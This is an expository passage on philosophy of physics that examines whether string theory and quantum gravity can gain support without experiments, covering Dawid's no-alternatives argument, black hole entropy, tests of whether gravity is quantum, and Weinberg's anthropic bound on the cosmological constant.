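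Perturbation theory also yields five different string theories, each with its own set of forces. Theorists have found strong but indirect evidence that the five are equivalent. One relation, T-duality, matches a string theory in which a curled-up dimension has radius *R* to another in which the radius is 1/*R*, measured in string lengths. Another, S-duality, matches a theory with coupling *g*<sub>s</sub> to one with coupling 1/*g*<sub>s</sub>, so a calculation that is too hard in one theory may be easy in the other. These relations led theorists to propose that the five theories approximate a single underlying theory, M-theory, which has one more dimension. All the string dualities are still conjectures, but Dawid and Franzmann think the evidence for them points to a well-defined theory that nobody has yet written down. The philosophers James Read and Thomas Møller-Nielsen hold that physicists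 should not speak of one theory until they can say what the five descriptions have in common.

General relativity was in a much better position in 1916, because Einstein had the full equations and physicists could calculate predictions from them. A string theorist must first choose a shape for the extra dimensions, so a failed prediction would refute that choice rather than the theory. A collider that reached the Planck scale could probably still settle whether string theory is correct, since experimenters could look for the strings' vibrations directly. At lower energies, physicists know of very few results that the theory rules out.

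### Dawid's framework

Dawid asks whether an untested theory can be probable, which is a different question from whether it is worth working on. A physicist may pursue a theory without believing it, because it is the easiest to develop or offers good job prospects. Dawid argues that such reasons settle which theory to pursue only if the available theories look about equally promising, and physicists need some way to judge whether they do. He also thinks that knowing a theory is probably true is valuable in itself. For example, it would be valuable to know that a comet impact probably killed the dinosaurs even if nobody expected ever to prove it.

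He calls a theory successful if it is viable, meaning that its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect within a given range, such as up to a certain energy. He avoids the word "true" partly because physicists rely on theories they know are incomplete or even inconsistent. The definition also keeps his arguments from supporting theories that predict nothing, since these would be trivially viable.

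The framework rests on what Dawid calls limitations to scientific underdetermination, meaning limits on how many possible theories fit the existing data. Physicists who have found one such theory have good reason to expect it to survive the next experiments if only one or two are possible, but little reason if there are a thousand that disagree about the results. Dawid points out that physicists already assume something like this limit whenever they trust a well-tested theory to predict a new experiment, because the old data alone would support any rival that fitted them equally well. He argues that three kinds of observation can support the same assumption when the theory is untested.

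The no-alternatives argument, which Dawid also applies to the Higgs boson, relies on the fact that a long search for rival theories is more likely to fail if few exist.

The unexpected-explanation argument holds that when a theory solves problems it was not designed to solve, this suggests that few theories are possible. Suppose each problem can be solved by exactly one possible theory. If only two theories are possible, a theory built for one problem has about an even chance of solving any other. With a thousand possible theories, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. The classic example is the appearance of the graviton in string theory, which was first developed to describe the strong force. String theorists also cite the theory's account of the entropy of certain black holes.

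The meta-inductive argument, on which the other two lean for support, is that similar theories in the same field were later confirmed.

Some arguments that impress physicists do not convince Dawid. He rejects appeals to a theory's beauty because there is no agreed way to measure beauty, and because the inference from beauty to success does not depend on any observation of the world. He also doubts that a theory deserves trust for having led to new mathematics. Nobody has explained why a viable theory should produce an unusual amount of new mathematics, and a theory of a more complicated world than ours might produce even more.

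Dawid also concedes that none of his three arguments is strong by itself. A search for alternatives may fail because the scientists were not clever or diligent enough. A theory may solve several problems because the problems share a deeper connection, which other theories could explain just as well. Past successes are weak evidence if the new theory is of a different kind. Dawid hopes that each argument can make up for weaknesses in the others. A lack of cleverness would explain a failed search, but not a record of successful predictions. In his view, string theory needs all three arguments because it is so much harder and less well understood than its predecessors.

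### The no-alternatives argument as a calculation

*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) puts part of this reasoning into Bayesian form. Its model has four variables: the number of possible rivals to the theory, the difficulty of the problem, the outcome of the search for rivals, and whether the theory agrees with all past and future observations. The number of rivals affects both the outcome of the search and the theory's chance of agreeing with those observations. The difficulty, which also covers the scientists' abilities and resources, affects only the outcome of the search.

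They assume that extra rivals never make a search for rivals more likely to fail or the known theory more likely to be right. They also assume that the search result is evidence about the theory only through what it indicates about the number of rivals. If that number affects both the search's chance of failing and the theory's chance of being right, a failed search must raise the theory's probability. This holds even for people who think there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain of it.

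If we distinguish only between "few" and "many" rivals and hold the difficulty fixed, the increase is

$$P(T\mid F)-P(T)=\frac{y(1-y)(t_1-t_2)(f_1-f_2)}{P(F)}$$

*T* means that the theory succeeds, and *F* that the search finds no rival. The probability that there are few rivals is *y*. The theory succeeds with probability *t*<sub>1</sub> if there are few and *t*<sub>2</sub> if there are many, and the search fails with probability *f*<sub>1</sub> or *f*<sub>2</sub> in the same two cases. Suppose that *y* is 0.3, the theory succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.1, and the search fails with probability 0.9 or 0.5:

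1. Before the search, the theory's probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.
2. The probability that the search fails is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.
3. After it fails, the probability that there are few rivals rises from 0.3 to 0.27/0.62, or about 0.44.
4. The theory's probability is now 0.44 × 0.8 + 0.56 × 0.1, or about 0.40.

Now suppose the problem is so hard that scientists would probably miss the rivals even if there were many, so *f*<sub>2</sub> is 0.9 instead of 0.5. Then *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub> is zero, and the failed search does not raise the theory's probability.

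| Assumptions | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| As in the steps above | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Very hard problem (*f*<sub>2</sub> = 0.9) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Even chance that the problem is very hard | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Sceptic about few rivals (*y* = 0.05) | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Optimist about few rivals (*y* = 0.7) | 0.59 | 0.67 |

In the third row, the probability that the problem is very hard also rises, from 0.50 to 0.59. The failed search thus supports the claim that the problem is very hard more than it supports the theory. Dawid and colleagues recognise this possibility and admit that they cannot show in general which of the two gains more support. Dawid counts confirmation as *significant* only if it leads to a high probability from a wide range of starting points. With these numbers the no-alternatives argument falls well short of that standard, since the sceptic and the optimist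 both end up close to where they began. The first row would end above 0.5 only if scientists facing many rivals had less than about a 29 per cent chance of missing them all.

Philosophers have raised two objections to the formal argument. Philippe van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument: an empiricist note*, contends that the proof begs the question, because it cannot convince anyone who did not already accept non-empirical confirmation. An empiricist who denies that a failed search is any guide to the number of rivals can set *f*<sub>1</sub> equal to *f*<sub>2</sub>, and the model gives no reason to do otherwise. Tushar Menon argues, apparently in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), that the effect is significant only for people who start with implausibly tailored, or "gerrymandered", beliefs about how many rivals there are. Dawid replies in *Does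 the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the beliefs required are plausible in a successful field of research. He may be right, but the argument then depends on the field's past successes for most of its strength.

The result also depends on how one counts theories. Dawid and colleagues count theories as one if they differ only in the value of a parameter, and leave finer distinctions to scientists. They say that physicists who trusted the Higgs mechanism left open whether the Higgs boson was elementary or made of other particles, so a theory with a composite Higgs boson would not have counted as a rival. If physicists also count string theory with its whole landscape as one theory, they reduce the number of rivals, but they can infer little about what an experiment would find from a high probability for something so broad.

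### The string wars and the Munich workshop

Two books brought the dispute to a wide public in 2006. Peter Woit of Columbia University called his *Not Even Wrong*, a jibe that *The Admiral of the String Theory Wars* (Nautilus, 2015) traces to the physicist Wolfgang Pauli. Woit complains that string theory makes no prediction that could prove false. In *The Trouble with Physics*, Lee Smolin, who had helped develop a rival approach, loop quantum gravity, argued that string theorists had taken too large a share of academic posts and that physicists were neglecting other ideas as a result.

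Dawid can accept much of what Woit says about testing and still deny that string theory is mere speculation. Smolin's complaint is more awkward for him, because a failure to find rivals to string theory is unsurprising if few people have had the time and money to look for them. In the model, this lack of time and money has the same effect as a very hard problem.

In *Defend the Integrity of Physics*, published in *Nature* in 2014, the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk appealed to Popper and insisted that theories about the universe must be testable to count as science. In December 2015 physicists and philosophers met in Munich for a workshop called "Why Trust a Theory?". David Gross, the string theorist who lost the bet on supersymmetry in 2016, had endorsed Dawid's book in a lecture at Princeton in 2014. Carlo Rovelli, another founder of loop quantum gravity, opposed it. He granted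 that scientists always use non-empirical arguments to decide what to work on, but warned that science becomes unreliable if they treat these arguments as confirmation.

Dawid answered that his critics had mistaken the philosophers' sense of "confirmation" for the physicists' stronger one. He compared non-empirical evidence to testimony. Seeing something for oneself is always better than hearing about it, he argued, but enough reliable witnesses can justify belief, and we learn from experience how reliable they are. He also conceded that non-empirical evidence has never settled a question in any science.

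After these concessions, Dawid and Rovelli disagree mostly about how strong the evidence is, which Dawid does not try to quantify. Evidence can also lower a theory's probability. Physicists who expected superpartners at the LHC partly because they believed in string theory should now believe in it somewhat less.

The historian van Dongen (2021), in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*, finds fault with both sides. Van Dongen argues that Copernicus's work would not have counted as proper science for decades under Ellis and Silk's criterion. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the planets circle the Sun, but astronomers had no effective way to test this against the older system until Galileo observed the phases of Venus in 1610. Scientists also disagree about what is testable. Some critics regard dark matter and dark energy as ways of evading refutation, while Ellis calls them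 well established.

The example of Copernicus is a reason not to demand that a theory be tested in the near future. It is compatible with requiring falsifiability in Popper's logical sense, since Copernicus's theory implied phases of Venus that nobody could yet see. It shows that astronomers in 1580 would have been wrong to stop working on the idea, but not that they should have believed it.

Van Dongen cites the historian Thomas Kuhn against Dawid. Kuhn found that scientists choose between theories by weighing different virtues, much as people weigh moral values, rather than by following a formal procedure. A physicist who shares the outlook of a theory's inventors is also more likely to find the arguments for it convincing. This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for confidence in a theory, though Dawid does not offer one. It also makes it harder to treat string theorists'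 confidence as a neutral assessment of the evidence.

### Whether string theory lacks rivals

The most direct objection to the no-alternatives argument is that alternatives exist. Oriti (2017) works on quantum gravity, a field with several competing approaches. *No alternative to proliferation* argues that a theory can appear to have no rivals because its supporters define the problem so that only their theory qualifies, or because they dismiss the others as too undeveloped to count. In both cases, someone has already decided what a good theory must do or how far it must have progressed, and the no-alternatives argument adds weight to that judgement without testing it.

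Oriti is particularly doubtful about comparing how far research programmes have developed. A large programme will have more results than a small one, and a fair comparison would have to allow for the people and money that each has received. Oriti also considers the first explanation proposed for a new phenomenon. It briefly has no rivals, but this hardly makes it more likely to be right. Dawid can answer that his argument requires a long search for alternatives. But people do propose rivals during a long search, and scientists must then decide whether to take them seriously.

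Dawid's reply depends on what problem string theory is supposed to solve. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he notes that string theory adds gravity to the framework of modern particle physics, whereas other approaches try only to construct a quantum theory of gravity. If the task is to describe all the forces in one theory, string theory has few serious competitors. But Oriti explicitly rejects this kind of requirement as part of the definition of quantum gravity, and nobody knows whether nature combines the forces in this way. The failed search for alternatives therefore supports a conditional claim, that *if* there is a unified theory, string theory is a good candidate for it. Belief in string theory also requires a reason to think that there is a unified theory.

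Oriti finds the unexpected-explanation argument more convincing, but only once a theory has succeeded at its original task. String theory's original task was to explain the strong force, and another theory did that. Even if one counts quantum gravity as the original task, string theory's success at it is what the argument is meant to help establish. Oriti adds that physicists must develop other theories to find out whether an unexpected success belongs to one theory or to a principle that many theories share.

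Oriti's remedy is to develop as many rival theories as possible, especially when experiments are scarce, since a rival may suggest a new test. Oriti would also count it against a theory if long effort had brought it no closer to an experiment. This would give physicists a reason to put more of their effort elsewhere, though it would not show that the theory was wrong. The proposal is compatible with most of what Dawid says and would help his argument, because a failure to find rivals means more when many people have looked for them.

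### The dispute in 2026

Dawid recalls that in the 1990s string theorists were highly confident and expected to complete the theory before long. Progress then slowed, and many of them now argue in public that the theory is worth pursuing but avoid saying that it is likely to be correct. Dawid maintains that the arguments for its viability look no weaker than they did 25 years ago. A sceptic could object that another 25 years without a complete formulation ought to have weakened them. If physicists cannot complete string theory, they may also be poor judges of how many other theories are possible.

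In *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, a column for *Quanta Magazine*, Wolchover (2026) found that the two camps disagreed as much as ever. Woit still calls string theory a failure, and he filed the column under "This Week's Hype" on his blog, Not Even Wrong. Hossenfelder called the theory "undead" in 2024. Yet in Wolchover's experience, a typical high-energy theorist at a prestigious university still gives it a good chance of being at least partly correct. Wolchover wrote the column in response to a series of calculations that derive a key equation of string theory from general assumptions. Some physicists see these calculations as evidence that no other theory is possible, and even Hossenfelder said that one of the resulting papers strengthened the case for strings.

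Physicists in general are less convinced than the specialists. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people to an online questionnaire that the American Physical Society's magazine ran in the summer of 2025. Asked which candidate was most likely to provide a theory of quantum gravity, 18.9 per cent chose string theory, more than any other named theory. However, "no opinion" was the most common answer, the other approaches to quantum gravity together received 23.1 per cent, and 17.7 per cent of respondents thought that gravity was not quantum at all. Anyone could take part, so the figures are only a rough guide to what physicists believe, but they suggest that many are not convinced that string theory is the only serious candidate.

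Some theorists still hope for an indirect test. Cumrun Vafa of Harvard and his colleagues have proposed that one extra dimension, the "dark dimension", could be as large as about a micrometre. Gravity would then depart from Newton's law at about that distance, and experimenters in Austria plan to look for this with a torsion balance, which measures very weak forces by the twisting of a fibre. Woit has dismissed this as hype too. A positive result would make string theory considerably more plausible, although other theories can also have extra dimensions. A negative result would count against the dark dimension but hardly against string theory, because few string theorists expected a dimension that large.

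## Quantum gravity: consistency and thought experiments as evidence

A theory of quantum gravity has to agree with general relativity and with quantum mechanics wherever experiments have confirmed them. The two are hard to combine, and many theorists hope that very few combinations are consistent. If so, calculations and thought experiments could partly replace experiments that nobody can carry out. The most widely accepted result of this kind is a formula for the entropy of a black hole, which no observation has tested.

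### The entropy of a black hole

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same from outside. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system practically never decreases. In 1972 Jacob Bekenstein, a doctoral student of John Wheeler's, noticed that black holes seem to offer a way round this law. Wüthrich (2017), in *Are black holes about information?*, reconstructs the argument, which in outline runs:

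1. Someone lowers a box of hot gas into a black hole. Nobody outside can check what becomes of the gas's entropy.
2. If the second law still holds, the black hole must gain at least as much entropy as the box contained.
3. Hawking had proved a year earlier that the area of a black hole's horizon cannot decrease. Bekenstein could find no other property of a black hole that resembled entropy in this way.
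4. The entropy of a black hole is therefore proportional to its area.

Few physicists took this seriously at first. Anything with entropy should also have a temperature, and warm bodies radiate, whereas nothing was supposed to escape from a black hole. Hawking then calculated how quantum fields behave near a horizon and found that black holes do radiate. In Planck units, which set *G*, *c*, Planck's constant *ħ* and Boltzmann's constant equal to 1, a black hole of mass *M* without spin or charge has the temperature

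$$T=\frac{1}{8\pi M}$$

The entropy follows from this. A small addition of mass *dM* raises the entropy by *dM*/*T*, or 8π*M dM*, and adding up these increases gives 4π*M*<sup>2</sup>. The horizon has a radius of 2*M* and so an area *A* of 16π*M*<sup>2</sup>, which means that

$$S=\frac{A}{4}$$

Bekenstein had estimated the factor as (ln 2)/8π, about nine times smaller than Hawking's ¼.

A black hole with the mass of the Sun has a horizon of about 110 square kilometres and an entropy of about 10<sup>77</sup>, whereas the Sun's own entropy is only about 10<sup>58</sup>. The black hole's temperature is 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin. Radiation left over from the Big Bang fills space at 2.7 kelvin, so the black hole absorbs far more than it emits, and astronomers have no realistic way to detect its emission. Much lighter black holes would be hotter, but nobody has found one. LIGO's measurements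 of GW250114 support the area theorem in step 3, but that theorem comes from general relativity without quantum mechanics and could be true even if black holes had no entropy.

### What Strominger and Vafa counted

If black holes behave like other warm objects, a black hole with entropy *S* should have about *e*<sup>*S*</sup> possible microscopic states. General relativity describes a black hole by its mass, spin and charge alone, so it provides no such states to count. Strominger and Vafa's 1996 paper *Microscopic Origin of the Bekenstein-Hawking Entropy* used string theory to count them for one special class of black holes.

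These black holes exist in a spacetime with five large dimensions instead of four. They are also extremal, which means that they carry as much charge as their mass allows, and their temperature is zero. The calculation relies on D-branes, surfaces in string theory on which strings can end:

1. At a very small string coupling, gravity is so weak that no black hole forms. The charged object is a set of D-branes wrapped around the curled-up dimensions.
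2. The object has two charges, *Q*<sub>H</sub> and *Q*<sub>F</sub>. The first is the number of units of momentum around a curled-up circle, and the second determines how many independent ways the branes can move. Write *N* for ½*Q*<sub>F</sub><sup>2</sup>. For large *Q*<sub>H</sub>, the number of states with these charges is roughly the exponential of 2π√(*Q*<sub>H</sub>(*N* + 1)).
3. As the coupling increases, gravity becomes stronger until the object is a black hole. Supersymmetry ensures that the count stays the same to a good approximation.
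4. A quarter of this black hole's horizon area is 2π√(*Q*<sub>H</sub>*N*).

The exponent in step 2 and the area in step 4 differ by about 5 per cent if *N* is 10 and by 0.05 per cent if *N* is 1,000. This is as good a match as anyone could expect, since the area formula is reliable only for large charges.

The result impressed string theorists because nobody had designed the theory to explain black hole entropy, and the calculation contained no number they could adjust to produce the factor of ¼. It is one of the main examples of Dawid's unexpected-explanation argument. But the third step also depends on the conjecture that the same physics can be described in terms of either open or closed strings. *Conceptual Analysis of Black Hole Entropy in String Theory* (De Haro, van Dongen and colleagues, 2019) identifies three further weaknesses: the supersymmetry, the extra dimension and the approximations.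 Within about two years of the original result, theorists had extended it to spinning black holes, some in four dimensions and some that were not extremal. Yet *Life, the universe, and everything* (2018) notes that nobody had derived the formula for the simplest realistic case, a four-dimensional black hole with no charge or spin.

### An untested formula as evidence

Wüthrich objects that physicists treat the entropy formula as if it were data, although nobody has observed any of the thermodynamic properties of black holes. He quotes an obituary of Bekenstein in which the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim called these properties "the only really solid piece of information we have" for building a theory of quantum gravity.

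Wüthrich also rejects Bekenstein's 1973 argument that the resemblance between a black hole's area and entropy is more than formal. Bekenstein equated the area with the information the black hole hides from an outside observer, and equated missing information with thermodynamic entropy. Wüthrich objects that if a demon told an observer the position and speed of every molecule in a gas, the observer's uncertainty would vanish but the gas's thermodynamic entropy would stay the same. Wüthrich grants that black holes may have entropy even if Bekenstein's argument fails, and that physicists were persuaded mainly by Hawking's calculation.

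Wallace (2017), in *The case for black hole thermodynamics, Part II*, defends the consensus. He concedes that the evidence is not empirical. But he points out that string theory also reproduces small corrections to the formula, and that calculations treating general relativity as an ordinary quantum theory at low energies give the same entropy. He thinks such precise agreement would be hard to explain unless these unfinished theories were parts of a single consistent one. Corbeel and De Haro (2026), in *Black Holes are about Quantum Information*, also call the theoretical evidence robust, but they treat the idea that a black hole is an ordinary quantum system as a modelling assumption rather than an established result.

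Wallace gives good reasons to believe the formula, but these do not make it strong evidence for string theory. Hawking needed only general relativity and quantum field theory, under conditions where both should be reliable. String theory reduces to these at low energies, so it ought to give the same entropy, and a clear mismatch would have suggested that it was inconsistent. Passing this check makes string theory more credible. However, Strominger and Vafa's black holes belong to a five-dimensional world with exact supersymmetry, unlike ours, so a theory can evidently pass the check without describing nature.

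Supporters of rival theories say that theirs pass this test too. In 1996 Rovelli used loop quantum gravity to derive a black hole entropy proportional to the horizon's area, but only up to a constant, which the theory's supporters then choose to obtain the factor of ¼. String theory deserves some extra credit for needing no such choice. Otherwise the formula hardly affects the odds between the two theories, because physicists expect it under both, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1.

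### Eppley and Hannah's thought experiment

All these calculations assume that gravity obeys quantum mechanics. In 1977 Kenneth Eppley and Eric Hannah tried to prove that it must. They supposed that gravity was classical and matter was quantum, and looked for a contradiction.

In quantum mechanics, a wave of wavelength λ comes in units that each carry a momentum of 2π*ħ*/λ, so short waves deliver large kicks. A classical wave has no minimum momentum. If gravity is classical, an experimenter could therefore in principle make a gravitational wave with a very short wavelength and almost no momentum. The argument, which Albers, Kiefer and Reginatto (2008), in *Measurement Analysis and Quantum Gravity*, set out and criticise, then goes as follows:

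1. The experimenter prepares a particle with a precisely known momentum. By the uncertainty principle, its position is spread over a wide region.
2. The gravitational wave scatters off the particle, and detectors record where the scattered wave came from. This could locate the particle to within about one wavelength.
3. Suppose that this measurement collapses the particle's wave function to a small region. Its momentum must then become uncertain by at least *ħ*/2Δ*x*, where Δ*x* is the size of the region. For an electron located to within the width of an atom, 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, this means an uncertainty in speed of about 580 kilometres per second. The wave had too little momentum to supply such a kick, so either the uncertainty principle fails or momentum is not conserved.
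4. Suppose instead that the wave function does not collapse. The wave then reveals its shape without disturbing it. If the particle is one of an entangled pair, a measurement on its distant partner changes its wave function at once. An observer who monitored it with gravitational waves would see the change and could receive messages faster than light.
5. Both possibilities violate an accepted principle, so gravity cannot be classical.

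The philosophers Nick Huggett and Craig Callender replied in 2001 that a theory can violate an accepted principle without contradicting itself. Nobody has tested the conservation of momentum under these conditions, so a defender of classical gravity could give it up there. They also objected that the dilemma depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics, since some interpretations have no collapse. Experimental evidence limits this second objection. In the many-worlds interpretation, which has no collapse, the simplest way to add classical gravity is to let matter in all the worlds contribute to the field. Don Page and C. D. Geilker used radioactive decays to decide where to place heavy masses, and in 1981 reported that a sensitive balance responded only to where the masses actually were.

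In *Why Eppley and Hannah's Experiment Isn't*, Mattingly concluded that the apparatus would be so massive that it would lie inside its own Schwarzschild radius, the size at which an object becomes a black hole. Thought experiments may ignore cost and engineering, but here gravity itself prevents the measurement. If no possible experiment could expose the conflict, the case against classical gravity is much weaker. *The Necessity of Quantizing Gravity* (2015) maintains that a modified detector would work in principle.

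Kent (2018), in *Simple Refutation of the Eppley-Hannah argument*, considers Mattingly's criticism incomplete because a contradiction in another possible universe might still reveal a conceptual problem in ours. Kent's own reply is that a classical wave need not respond to the whole wave function. If it responds only to what events in the particle's past could have determined through influences no faster than light, it cannot carry faster-than-light messages.

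Feynman's sticky-bead thought experiment was more successful because his aim was more modest. He asked what general relativity implies, and other physicists could check his answer against the theory's equations. Eppley and Hannah wanted to rule out every theory that combines classical gravity with quantum matter, including theories nobody had yet thought of.

### Testing whether gravity is quantum

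Oppenheim has since developed a theory of this kind. Gravity remains classical, but its response to matter is partly random, so a gravitational wave could not locate a particle as precisely as Eppley and Hannah's argument requires. The randomness also makes the theory testable. In 2023 Oppenheim and his colleagues showed that the less gravity disturbs particles that are in two places at once, the more spacetime must fluctuate. Experimenters can lower the upper bound on the disturbance by keeping particles in this state for longer, and the upper bound on the fluctuations by measuring gravitational forces more precisely. If both bounds became too low to satisfy this trade-off, they would rule the theory out.

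A more direct test, which two groups proposed in 2017, would look for entanglement produced by gravity. *The Information Locally Stored in Quantum Fields* (2026) describes the set-up, in which two particles each follow two paths at once. The gravitational attraction is strongest for the two paths that lie closest together, and it shifts the phase of that part of the quantum state by

$$\varphi=\frac{Gm^2\tau}{\hbar d}$$

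where *m* is the mass of each particle, *d* the distance between the two paths and τ the time the particles spend on them. If this shift differs enough from those for the other pairs of paths, the particles become entangled, so that neither has a definite quantum state of its own. For particles of 10<sup>−14</sup> kilograms, 0.2 millimetres apart for 2.5 seconds, the shift is about 0.8 radians, which is large enough to detect.

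The energies are tiny, so the test needs no collider, but it is still far off. Experimenters would have to put a diamond of 10<sup>−14</sup> kilograms, about 2 micrometres wide, in two places at once, separated by about a hundred times its width. A group in Vienna has demonstrated quantum interference with clusters of sodium atoms, which are among the heaviest objects to have shown it, but the diamond is some 30 million times heavier than each cluster.

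Physicists now have better control over heavier particles held by light or electric fields. *Stability Thresholds for Gravitationally Induced Entanglement in Shielded Setups* (2026) cites two recent advances. In 2025 Kamba, Hara and Aikawa reduced the uncertainty in a levitated particle's motion below its usual quantum minimum, and in 2026 another group cooled two kinds of rocking motion in a tiny rotor to their lowest possible energy. Neither experiment separated a particle into two distant places. In October 2026 the white paper *1-10 Hz matter-wave interferometer to test the spin entanglement witness* (2026) was still proposing the instrument for the full test. Its designers must also keep vibrations, stray electric forces and small changes in the Earth's gravity from hiding the effect.

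Physicists disagree about what a positive result would prove. The original argument was that "if gravity were a classical field, it could never entangle two particles". In 2025 a paper in *Nature* claimed that classical theories of gravity can produce entanglement, and Lajos Diósi published a rebuttal within weeks. *Gravity-induced entanglement is not a theory-independent witness of nonclassicality* (2025) argues that whether entanglement implies quantum gravity depends on which theories one considers.

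*Detectability of post-Newtonian classical and quantum gravity via quantum clock interferometry* (2025) explains one loophole. A gravitational field with no quantum properties of its own could still produce entanglement if it depended on which path each particle took. To exclude this, the experiment would have to end within roughly the time light takes to travel between the particles, which is less than a trillionth of a second if they are 0.2 millimetres apart.

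Detecting entanglement created by gravity would count heavily against theories such as Oppenheim's, in which gravity cannot create it. But it would not help physicists choose between string theory and loop quantum gravity, since supporters of both expect it. If experimenters found no entanglement and could rule out noise as the cause, the result would matter more, because it would contradict an assumption that nearly all approaches to quantum gravity share.

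### Deriving string theory from general assumptions

Theorists have also tried to show that consistency leads to string theory in particular. In a method called the bootstrap, they list properties that any sensible theory should have and work out which formulas for scattering satisfy them. Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, arrive in this way at two formulas from string theory, one for open strings and one for closed strings. With suitable units and the simplest choice of masses, the first, which Gabriele Veneziano proposed in 1968, is

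$$A(s,t)=\frac{\Gamma(-s)\,\Gamma(-t)}{\Gamma(-s-t)}$$

Here *s* is the square of the collision energy, −*t* is the square of the momentum the particles exchange, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The formula becomes infinite when *s* is 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each value corresponds to a vibration of the string.

Cheung and colleagues begin with standard requirements. For example, probabilities must be sensible, and the result must respect special relativity. They then add two assumptions:

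- **Ultrasoftness.** At high energies, scattering must become rarer as the exchanged momentum grows, and there must be no limit to how steeply it falls. In Veneziano's formula, doubling *s* divides the amplitude by about a thousand when *t* is −10 and by about a million when *t* is −20.
- **Minimal zeros.** At each infinite value of the amplitude, the strength of the corresponding interaction depends on *t*. It must vanish at certain values of *t* for the theory to be consistent, and the second assumption is that it vanishes nowhere else.

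Remarkably, the masses and spins of the particles then follow from the calculation. But the paper assumes more than its title suggests. As *Bootstrapping Fermionic Veneziano Amplitudes from Regge Zeros* (2026) points out, there is a limit to how soft quantum field theories can be, so the first assumption excludes quantum field theory, the framework of established particle physics. It also excludes known variations on Veneziano's formula, called *q*-deformations.

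Theorists do have a reason to want soft scattering, because calculated probabilities for gravity exceed 1 near the Planck scale, as they did for W bosons without a Higgs boson. For W bosons, however, the amplitude only had to level off. The second assumption is a preference for the simplest formula, and no known physical principle requires it.

*IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* (2026) replaces the assumption of minimal zeros with the condition that a number describing low-energy scattering be as small as possible, and again obtains Veneziano's formula. The result therefore depends less on one way of defining simplicity, but the calculation still assumes a form of ultrasoftness. Both derivations also cover only the first approximation to scattering, in which strings do not repeatedly split and rejoin.

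A proof of uniqueness improves on a failed search for alternatives because it does not depend on how hard anyone has looked. Someone who already believes that scattering in nature is ultrasoft should find string theory considerably more plausible after these calculations, while others have mainly learned that ultrasoftness is the assumption to question.

### A successful theory without a proof of consistency

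Particle physicists relied for decades on theories that nobody had proved to be consistent. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the type of theory that now describes the weak and strong nuclear forces, with electromagnetism as its simplest case. Physicists used approximations and computer simulations to test its predictions, and the discoveries of the W and Higgs bosons confirmed much of the physics built on it. But mathematicians still lacked a proof that the quantum theory made sense without these approximations, as *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains.

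On 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced a formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. A computer can check that each step of a formal proof is valid, but experts still have to decide whether the theorem means what its authors say it does. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found the first version of the theorem slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed.

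String theorists can fairly cite the history of Yang–Mills theory against anyone who rejects their theory merely because it lacks a rigorous formulation. But the comparison gives them limited support, because Yang–Mills theory lacked only a proof, while string theory still lacks its full equations. The proof also came more than forty years after the discovery of the W boson, so physicists' confidence in Yang–Mills theory had long rested on experiments.

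## The cosmological constant: a prediction in the form of a distribution

String theory's landscape makes the theory harder to test, but it may also help explain the cosmological constant, which physicists have failed to derive from any known law. In 1987, eleven years before astronomers measured the constant, Steven Weinberg argued that observers could expect to find it within a certain range. This prediction is unusual because it gives only the probabilities of different values.

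### The size of the mismatch

The cosmological constant, Λ, is a term in Einstein's equations that acts like an energy density of empty space. Matter thins out as the universe expands, but this vacuum energy does not. A positive vacuum energy eventually makes the expansion accelerate. *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant* (Barnes, Elahi and colleagues, 2018) gives the measured density as 5.98 × 10<sup>−27</sup> kilograms per cubic metre, or the mass of three or four hydrogen atoms in each cubic metre.

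Quantum theory suggests a far larger number. Fields fluctuate even in empty space, and fluctuations up to an energy *E* should contribute a density of roughly *E*<sup>4</sup>, in units where *ħ* and *c* are 1. The measured density corresponds to an *E* of about 0.001 eV. Physicists understand the known fields well up to about 100 GeV, or 10<sup>11</sup> eV. That energy is 10<sup>14</sup> times higher, so including fluctuations up to it gives a density about 10<sup>56</sup> times too large. If the fluctuations continue to the Planck scale, the estimate is too large by a factor of about 10<sup>120</sup>.

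Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, call this common calculation deeply flawed, partly because it gives the vacuum the wrong pressure. A better method, based on the masses of the known particles, still leaves a mismatch of more than 50 orders of magnitude. Some unknown contribution could cancel the excess, but the cancellation would have to be much more precise than the one supersymmetry was meant to explain. Garriga and Vilenkin recall in *On likely values of the cosmological constant* that, until the late 1990s, almost everyone believed Λ had to be exactly zero.

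### Weinberg's bound

Weinberg considered what would follow if Λ took different values in different regions, or "subuniverses", of a much larger whole:

1. Galaxies form where matter is slightly denser than average, because gravity slows the expansion there and eventually reverses it.
2. The density of matter falls as the universe expands, while the vacuum energy stays the same and eventually dominates.
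3. From then on the expansion accelerates, and regions that have not yet begun to collapse never will.
4. If Λ is too large, this happens before any galaxy has formed. Without galaxies there are no later generations of stars, no planets and no astronomers.
5. Astronomers therefore find themselves only in subuniverses where Λ is below some limit, however rare these may be.

Weinberg (2000), in *The Cosmological Constant Problems*, gives the condition for a region to collapse as

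$$\rho_V<\frac{500}{729}\,\rho_R\,\delta_R^3$$

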